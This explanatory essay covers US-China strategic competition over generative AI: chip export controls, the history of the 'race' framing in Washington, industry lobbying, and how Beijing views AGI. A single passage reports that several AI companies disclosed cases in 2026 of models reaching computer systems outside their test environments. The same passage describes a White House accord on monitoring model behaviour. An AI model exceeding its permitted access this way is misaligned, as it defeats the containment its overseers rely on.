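# US-China strategic competition over generative AI as a national security priority

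## What are the United States and China competing over?

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a matter of national security. Washington restricts the sale of advanced computer chips to Chinese buyers, and Beijing is spending heavily so that China can make its own. American officials often call the rivalry a race, but they seldom say what would count as winning or what the winner would gain.

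The United States and China are competing over generative AI, which developers train on large amounts of data to produce text, code, images or actions. The main kind is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models also power "agents", programs that pursue a goal over many steps by browsing the web, writing code and operating other software. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

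### Building and running a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that turn an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the model an enormous quantity of text and other data. The model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction. After weeks or months, the weights encode a good deal about subjects such as grammar, chemistry and programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

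Post-training then makes the raw model useful. In one method, people compare answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. In another, a program checks mathematical answers or code and automatically rewards correct ones.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips. Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so more processing during use produces better answers. A country short of compute, the processing power used to train and run models, will therefore struggle both to train the best model and to serve one to millions of users.

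At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the computing for a single frontier training run cost about $500 million and would cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation of models. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Better algorithms, however, reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, by a factor of two to six each year according to one estimate. This is one reason a follower can reach last year's frontier for much less than the leader paid.

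The two countries have different shares of the money, electricity and skilled people needed for AI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave some of the figures in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025. China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data-centre builders face a growing shortage of power. The gap in skilled people is small. By Chan's figures, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

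Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a similar inventory. It says China has talent, cheap energy and plenty of data but is short of chips and capital. Anthropic has a stake in the conclusion that chips are decisive, because it competes with Chinese developers and uses the paper to ask for tighter controls on them. Chan largely agrees with the inventory itself, though.

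### Who makes the chips and the models

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs the chips that most developers want, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's designs and needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to do it. ASML is the only commercial seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuits onto silicon. Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, are among the suppliers of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

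China is trying to reproduce this whole chain at home. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series. SMIC, one of China's two largest chip manufacturers, is responsible for mass-producing advanced chips. Export controls (government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or services to other countries) prevent it from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC instead uses older lithography equipment and prints each fine layer in several passes, which produces more faulty chips and makes each good one cost more.

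Chinese firms buy domestic AI chips anyway. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, according to market research that Chan cites, domestic chips had nearly 41 percent, and Huawei accounted for about half of those sales.

As of late 2026, the leading American model developers are Anthropic, OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The Chinese internet companies Tencent and ByteDance also train large models. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

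Developers in the two countries also tend to release their models differently. The top American models are mostly closed. Customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back, but they never receive the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run and alter them. In the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), former White House official R. David Edelman compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe.

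The comparison slightly overstates how open open-weight models are, since many developers keep their training data private and users often learn little about what went into the model. But open-weight models still differ greatly from closed ones in practice. Users pay no fee to the developer, who cannot cut them off or recall the model if somebody removes its safeguards. Chinese labs may not continue to release their models this way, since Anthropic reports that they have begun to keep their best ones proprietary.

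Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities, blurs the line between the two camps. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Researchers have passed on strong abilities with as few as 1,000 examples from a better model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale, through networks of accounts that hide who is asking. These companies compete with the developers they accuse. Chan, who does not work for any of them, takes the accusations seriously but thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, because the same labs publish original research that American specialists respect. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, so by itself it cannot carry anyone past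 the frontier.

### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

Much of the American argument concerns systems more powerful than any chatbot. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed test, which makes it hard to treat AGI as the end of a race. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that nobody will get "some big memo" on the day AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already exists.

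The US government has since made the vocabulary harder to follow. At an AI summit in July 2025, President Trump complained that he could not stand the word "artificial" and said, "We should change the name. I actually mean that" (Washington Examiner, *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*). On September 29, 2026, he changed it through Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

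Trump's executive order tells US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) but doesn't change the law. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that SI covers whatever the existing statute counts as AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A program that suggests films meets that definition. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

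The White House's stated reason for the new name is that it "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Politico's reporters gave a different but compatible explanation, that the change was an attempt to rebrand AI amid calls to rein in its development (reproduced in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*).

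Adoption has been patchy. Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the same State Department web page, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using the older term. After Trump's September summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new name in a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In American documents since then, the capitalised phrase means AI of any kind, so an official who promises to lead the world in Super Intelligence may mean machines that surpass every human or just better government software.

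### What it means to make AI a national security priority

Calling a technology vital to national security gives officials justifications, and often legal powers, that they lack in ordinary economic policy. They can classify research and screen the people who do it, stop companies from selling to certain countries, and shut foreign firms out of domestic markets or cut them off from suppliers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can also fund the technology.

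Several of these tools are already in use. The first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In June 2026 Trump signed an order allowing the government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. Fortune (2026) noted that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. National security was therefore a reason both to inspect models and to leave developers alone.

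In October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Choosing an intelligence chief rather than the commerce secretary suggests that the government sees AI more as a security matter than as an industry. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American export controls, above all in semiconductors. Chan compares China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

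The case for treating AI as a national security priority depends on it being "dual-use", meaning that the same model serves civilian and military ends. Software security is the clearest example so far. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have used those bugs to break in.

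Dual use also makes it hard to restrict military uses of AI without restricting civilian ones. Nearly everyone who uses a frontier model is a civilian, and a rule that keeps chips from the Chinese army also keeps them from Chinese hospitals.

### Four meanings of "winning"

Trump said "We are leading China by a lot" in a clip that opens the Brookings podcast, but he did not say in what. People who talk about winning in AI may mean any of four things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

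People most often mean that the two countries are competing to have the best model. Developers compare models on standard tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and long tasks, and the United States leads on these tests. People who expect superintelligence care most about this competition because they think the first country to build it could get far ahead of all the others.

Winning can also mean using AI most widely at home, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Chan and Edelman both argue that this is the main aim of Chinese policy. Edelman said that American labs are "chasing the prize", while the Chinese government and its labs pursue applications. He added that a model with perfect test scores does little for a country if it stays in a lab or costs more than businesses will pay.

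A third meaning is the largest share of foreign markets. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and Chan notes that even Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. But American companies earn far more direct revenue from their models, because their customers have to pay. Governments care about more than the money, because a country whose businesses run on another country's AI has to worry about being cut off. Edelman heard Europeans express this fear about American suppliers at the 2026 Munich Security Conference.

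The last meaning is military advantage through better intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting, or control of drones. Anthropic writes that the Chinese army already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If so, an army can use a model that isn't the world's best. The model's military value depends on whether it works in the field and whether officers trust it, which public tests don't measure.

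Anthropic divides the contest somewhat differently, into intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience. The first three match the first three meanings in this section. Resilience, the ability to keep a country politically stable while AI upends its economy, is better seen as a condition for staying in the contest than as a prize. Anthropic leaves out military advantage because it sees that as a result of having the best models. It ranks intelligence first because, it argues, better models also win customers and spread faster. Chan doubts that everything depends on having the best model, and describes China as running "several different AI races" at once.

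The disagreement matters because a policy that helps a country win in one sense can hurt it in another. If the United States lets Nvidia sell its best chips to China, Nvidia gains a large market, but Chinese labs gain the compute they lack. When a Chinese developer publishes its model's weights, it attracts users from Japan to Africa and gives its American rivals a free copy of its work. Secrecy may protect a military advantage, but it also keeps useful tools from businesses that would have spread them through the economy.

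## How did AI become a contest with China in Washington's eyes?

Americans were calling AI a race with China five years before ChatGPT came out. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Lu traces the idea to 2017, when China's State Council, roughly the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles noticed at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and ranked the new contest at least equal to the space race.

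The race framing presents AI competition with China as a contest to reach a goal that one side must reach first. This framing has survived two changes of party in the White House, but officials have changed their minds about what that goal is and have changed their policies accordingly.

### 2017 to 2021: the fear of falling behind

In 2018 Congress used a defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2019 Trump signed the first executive order on AI. His second administration cites that order in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) as proof that he saw early how much AI leadership mattered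 to national security.

The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021. The commission's leaders wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They thought China had the talent and ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change, a forecast that ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* reproduces. In NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they expected world leadership to go to the country with the "most resilient and productive economic base", a claim about the whole economy that does not depend on anyone building AGI.

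VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* recounts that the commissioners wanted $40 billion for AI research and development, which they called a "modest down payment", and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in time. Lu adds that they wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial developers, and that they also wanted tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They did not want a complete break with China. Klein, in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes them as saying America could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce".

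The commission got part of what it asked for. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, more than double but far short of fivefold. The export controls of October 2022 went further than the request Lu describes, covering advanced chips as well as the machines that make them. Lu, relying on reporting by WIRED, connects these rules to a small group who had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

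### 2022 to 2024: AGI becomes the finish line

Shortly before the chip rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech that tied advanced computing to national security. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, treats the speech as the start of two years of steady measures against China's semiconductor industry.

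OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the rules. According to Transformer, senior officials then grew much more worried about AGI, and a set of linked beliefs spread through policy circles: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state dominate all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made versions of this argument to a wide audience in 2024 essays.

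These beliefs greatly affect policy. If AGI gives permanent dominance to whoever builds it first, a country that falls behind can't catch up five years later, as it could in an ordinary technological rivalry, so almost anything that delays the other side is worth doing. In January 2025, Axios reporters who had interviewed Biden's senior staff wrote that "every background conversation" had come back to China.

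Biden's own main text on the subject is calmer than that. He signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on October 24, 2024. In the sections that set out his policy, he warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors" and did not name China. He then gave federal agencies a long list of jobs:

- Agencies were to use every available legal power to bring foreign AI specialists to the United States, which he declared a national security priority.
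- The White House chief of staff's office was to coordinate faster permits for data centres and the clean power they need.
- The intelligence agencies had 180 days to find the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power could disrupt.
- The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute was to test frontier models before and after release, if developers agreed, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

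Biden treated the testing as part of staying ahead. He also wrote that America should measure its success partly by its leadership in "developing effective global norms", so his idea of winning included writing rules that other countries would accept.

The memorandum had little time to work. In January 2025 Biden issued another order, on data centres and power, and Harris repeated in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025) that it was "imperative" for America to remain the global leader. Trump took office six days later and, on his first day, revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum.

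The bluntest call for an AGI race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress on relations with China. Its November 2024 annual report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a paper that argues against racing. Biden had two months left in office, and Trump took a different approach. A year after the report, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a large federal AI programme, with an order that placed the country in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. But the mission pools government computing and data to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI, and private companies still build the frontier models.

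### 2025 and 2026: dominance, exports and self-policing

On the day of Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose quality surprised many Americans. David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", said R1 proved Trump right to scrap Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Sacks was using the race to justify fewer restrictions at home, after Biden's officials had used it to justify restrictions on China.

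The administration set out this view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's opening, reproduced in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated edition from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain the economic and military benefits. So the ecosystem's size and reach now mattered as much as having the most capable model. The plan's first chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems and to lead in applying them.

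The plan listed nearly a hundred federal actions, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). Lu identifies the main ones as removing regulatory barriers, speeding up the building of data centres, discouraging states from regulating AI, and getting government departments, above all the Pentagon, to buy more of it. Schmidt's circle was still influential, or at least satisfied with the plan. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank he backs, wrote in *Winning the AI Race* that it had "long advocated" the plan's military measures.

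The export effort moved fastest. Trump signed an order that July to promote sales of "full-stack" American AI, a package of chips, data storage, models and applications. In February 2026 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, took the offer to a summit in India. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told other governments to seek "strategic autonomy" by adopting the best technology quickly, and to give up on full self-sufficiency. He also called for rejecting attempts at global governance of AI, although sixteen months earlier Biden had considered leading such efforts part of winning the AI competition.

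The models themselves became the problem in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed cases in which their models had reached computer systems outside their test environments. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

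None of these terms concerns China or is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. Mascellino adds that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the accord allows for its measures to become law later.

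The race explains the accord's light touch better than it explains the accord's contents. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy, and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan from the same month, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Within days of the signing, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Trump therefore has a reason to let companies police themselves, even after an alarming summer.

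### Two strategies for the same race

Officials under both Biden and Trump said they were trying to beat China at AI, but they would have disagreed about what losing would look like.

The Biden strategy was to deny China advanced chips so that it could not reach AGI first. Sullivan, Chhabra and Buchanan pursued it inside the White House. Lu names Schmidt, SCSP, CSET and the RAND Corporation, a large research institute with close government ties, among those who appear to have shaped their thinking. Anthropic is the strategy's main supporter among the AI companies. For this camp, winning means having the most capable AI when capability becomes decisive. They argue, roughly, that AGI may come soon, that the first country to get it may keep its lead for good, that training it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and that America and its allies control the supply. Under those assumptions,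 a delay of even a year or two could decide the contest and would be worth the lost chip sales.

Sacks and several of Trump's other advisers think that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". They see AI much as people see operating systems or telephone networks. Developers write software for the chips they have, customers build on the models they know, and switching later is expensive. The country with the most users can set standards and earns the revenue to pay for the next generation. On this view, refusing to sell is a mistake because the customer will buy from Huawei instead. Sacks applies the argument to China too, saying it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to perfect its own. Nvidia agrees and has called export controls "misguided".

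The disagreement is largely about whether AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the belief in imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events have "effectively proven wrong". If he is right, China gains little of lasting importance from a few hundred thousand good chips, and America gives up a market for nothing by withholding them. But if AGI is close, the export strategy means selling a rival the one input it lacks. By the autumn of 2026, the administration was inspecting frontier models for national security risks and had its own accord on keeping them under control, so it was not acting as though Krishnan had settled the question.

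It is also uncertain whether Chinese labs would stay dependent on American chips. A lab can train on Nvidia chips today and switch to Huawei's when they are good enough, or it can refuse to buy Nvidia's at all. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing made its companies ask permission to buy it. Remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold by the spring of 2026. If China won't buy, the half of Sacks's argument that concerns China is much weaker, but the half that concerns other countries is unaffected.

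A government can partly combine the two strategies by selling widely to allies and nothing to China, but the strategies still conflict over neutral countries. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the military view of the race to building nuclear weapons and the economic view to securing oil. A government that holds the military view has to worry that a neutral country will smuggle chips onward or let spies into its data centres, while one that holds the economic view sees that country mostly as a customer.

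Both camps have money at stake, so knowing who profits doesn't help much in choosing between their strategies. Anthropic sells models and faces weaker competition if Chinese labs can't get chips. Nvidia loses revenue whenever controls forbid it to sell chips to a buyer, and the trade council representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls. Lu notes that Sacks has invested in several large technology companies, that Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which sells data and software to AI developers and the military. An article in Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift toward exports partly to technology companies wanting foreign customers after they had made what money they could behind the controls.

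### How technology companies used the argument

Lu's article draws heavily on a longer study, *When the chips are down*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim posted as an unpublished paper in April 2026. They aimed to trace how the industry used the race with China to promote policies including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu describes the method as that of a historian or investigative reporter. The evidence consists of advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress, submissions to government consultations, earlier press investigations, and records of contracts and donations. Lu compares what companies said about China with what they were asking for at the time and what they later received, and adds interviews with China specialists.

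As early as 2017, the *New Yorker* later reported, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI kept using the argument. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and tied it to every proposal, including faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

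Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as a defence against regulation in 2018, two years after he had been courting the Chinese government. He appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

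Companies that sell to the military used the contest with China to win business. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." It linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

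Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, used the argument against making developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that asked Californians to lobby their representatives and said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The reasoning was that testing takes time and money, so Chinese developers would gain ground because they would not have to do it. Graylin thinks this is wrong about China, because its AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world.

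Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. The bill's opponents had many arguments besides the one about China. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, noted that the industry also relied on ordinary economic arguments about innovation. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, describes how large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill "with all their might". Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

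Hashim and Lu both have ties to Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that was called Open Philanthropy until recently. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the centre where Lu is a resident journalist. Lu discloses these ties in part. The foundation also paid for work at CSET and RAND, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. These ties could make Hashim and Lu less critical of the chip-denial camp. To the article's credit, Lu names the foundation as part of the network behind Biden's strategy.

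### Did the companies persuade Washington?

There is little doubt that companies used the race to ask for things they wanted. The AI Now Institute writes in *US-China AI Race* that it had noticed the "AI arms race" framing gaining currency as early as 2019. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. It is much harder to tell whether policy would have been different without these companies.

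Officials had their own reasons to worry. China published its AI plan in 2017, and Congress set up the NSCAI the following year, when AGI was still a fringe topic. The fear of losing a technological lead to China has since persisted through one Democratic and two Republican presidential terms. Industry influence alone also can't explain why the government has acted against powerful companies. Nvidia lost sales because of the 2022 chip rules and fought them, but Biden's officials kept tightening them.

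But this reply assumes that officials and industry are more separate than they are. A former Google chief chaired the NSCAI, and Lu describes the rest of it as "stacked with industry insiders". Several of Trump's AI advisers came straight from venture capital or from companies with government contracts. When such a person says in an official document that America must beat China, it is hard to tell, probably even for that person, whether the statement reflects a security judgement or an industry's view of the world.

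The OpenAI pitch is weak evidence of influence, since at least one of the officials who looked into it saw through it. The military contracts are not much better evidence. Scale and Palantir, a data-analysis company that also won large Pentagon deals, warned about China and then prospered, but the Pentagon might have bought their products anyway. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Lu of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, much of the influence may run the other way, with companies talking about China because the people they lobby were already worried about it.

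The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. He says that policymakers who favour regulating AI start saying "we need to beat the Chinese" once he raises China. He has an obvious reason to think himself persuasive. Hashim has also said that lobbyists use the argument "because it works", though he co-wrote the study and so isn't an independent witness. Still, the mechanism Andreessen describes is believable, because policymakers already fear China and he only has to remind them of it while they are thinking about something else, such as safety testing.

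Studying lobbying in Washington can't show whether the fear is justified. A chip company can be right about chips, and Anthropic can be right that a Chinese lead would be dangerous even though it would gain from the policies it recommends. Lu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Graylin, who blames the loudest talk of decisive advantage on AI labs and their investors, also grants that the security worries behind American strategy are genuine. Whether the race is real depends on what China is doing and what advanced AI will be able to do.

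Corporate influence would be easier to judge from drafts than from slogans. Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models, which he first postponed for fear of losing America's lead, is a promising case. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the time developers were asked to give the government with a new model before release fell from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 in the signed version. The final text, published in the Federal Register (2026), includes the phrase "our global AI dominance". This safety measure shrank while Trump was publicly worrying about the race, but showing that a company was responsible would require finding out who spoke to him before he signed and what they asked for.

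## Does China's government see itself in the same race?

China's government openly competes with the United States in AI. It is much less clear whether it is also trying to build AGI first, and a good deal of American policy depends on the answer. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from people who work on AI safety, that America must slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Many who made such arguments to him first admitted that they weren't China experts. If Beijing isn't racing to build AGI, the claim that China won't slow down looks weaker, although Chinese companies could keep improving their models without a national race.

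### What Beijing has put in writing

The New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 reads as if China saw itself in a contest. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and planned for China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But many of the targets were industrial, including a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In his April 2026 testimony to Congress, Chan groups the plan with later programmes to bring AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices.

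The most important of those later programmes is AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025. It is modelled on Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign to bring the internet into every industry. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and AI-enabled devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Yi-Ling Lu, writing in Transformer, calls AI Plus the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint and notes that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In her reading, its most urgent purpose is to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems.

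AGI does appear in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026. The plan promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Lu takes to mean that the government hasn't committed to a particular approach. It uses more urgent language on semiconductors, calling for "extraordinary measures". The plan also makes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, a major priority. Chan adds that embodied AI is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

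Xi Jinping talks about AI in much the same way. *China's AI Strategy*, from the American Enterprise Institute in Washington, quotes the official summary of his remarks to a meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025. He listed China's strengths as data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market, and he called for closer ties between AI research and industry. He also warned that AI brings unprecedented risks along with its opportunities. But Xi also cares about rivalry, and in 2018 he told the Politburo that AI was a strategic means of gaining the initiative in global technological competition. That competition is over technology and industry in general, and a country can lead it without building AGI.

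### The Chinese term for AGI

Translators usually render the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) as "AGI". Lu points out that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" would be a more direct translation, and that the Chinese phrase suggests wide use across society more than a machine that rivals people. Chan gives an example in his newsletter, High Capacity: the Beijing city government's measures to promote "general-purpose AI" contain the usual support for computing, data, models and applications, with no hint of a radical transformation of society. Officials seem to use the phrase almost interchangeably with "AI".

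The phrase's appearance in the Five-Year Plan therefore proves little. An American may see a commitment to AGI where a Chinese official meant versatile software. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, because a company founder who does mean human-level AI uses the same words.

### Why many China specialists doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Lu that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. He told Thompson that Americans interpret every new result as a sign of how close AGI is, while China's leaders look at the same evidence without that conclusion in mind. But he says AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about".

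The government's own comparisons support him. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a transformative technology like the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country that gets electricity second isn't permanently subordinate to the first, and its gains depend on how many factories and homes use it. The policy journal *American Affairs* calls this view of AI as a general-purpose technology perhaps the most influential one in China, and says the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, by the Taiwanese scientist and entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, expresses it best.

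The state's actions also fit this view. Lu finds no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which she thinks the government would need to do to seriously pursue AGI by training ever larger models. Funding is also small by American standards. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chan told Congress that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency, adoption and robotics. To save computing, many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text.

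Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu's co-author on the lobbying study, goes further and calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Rendall and colleagues write more cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

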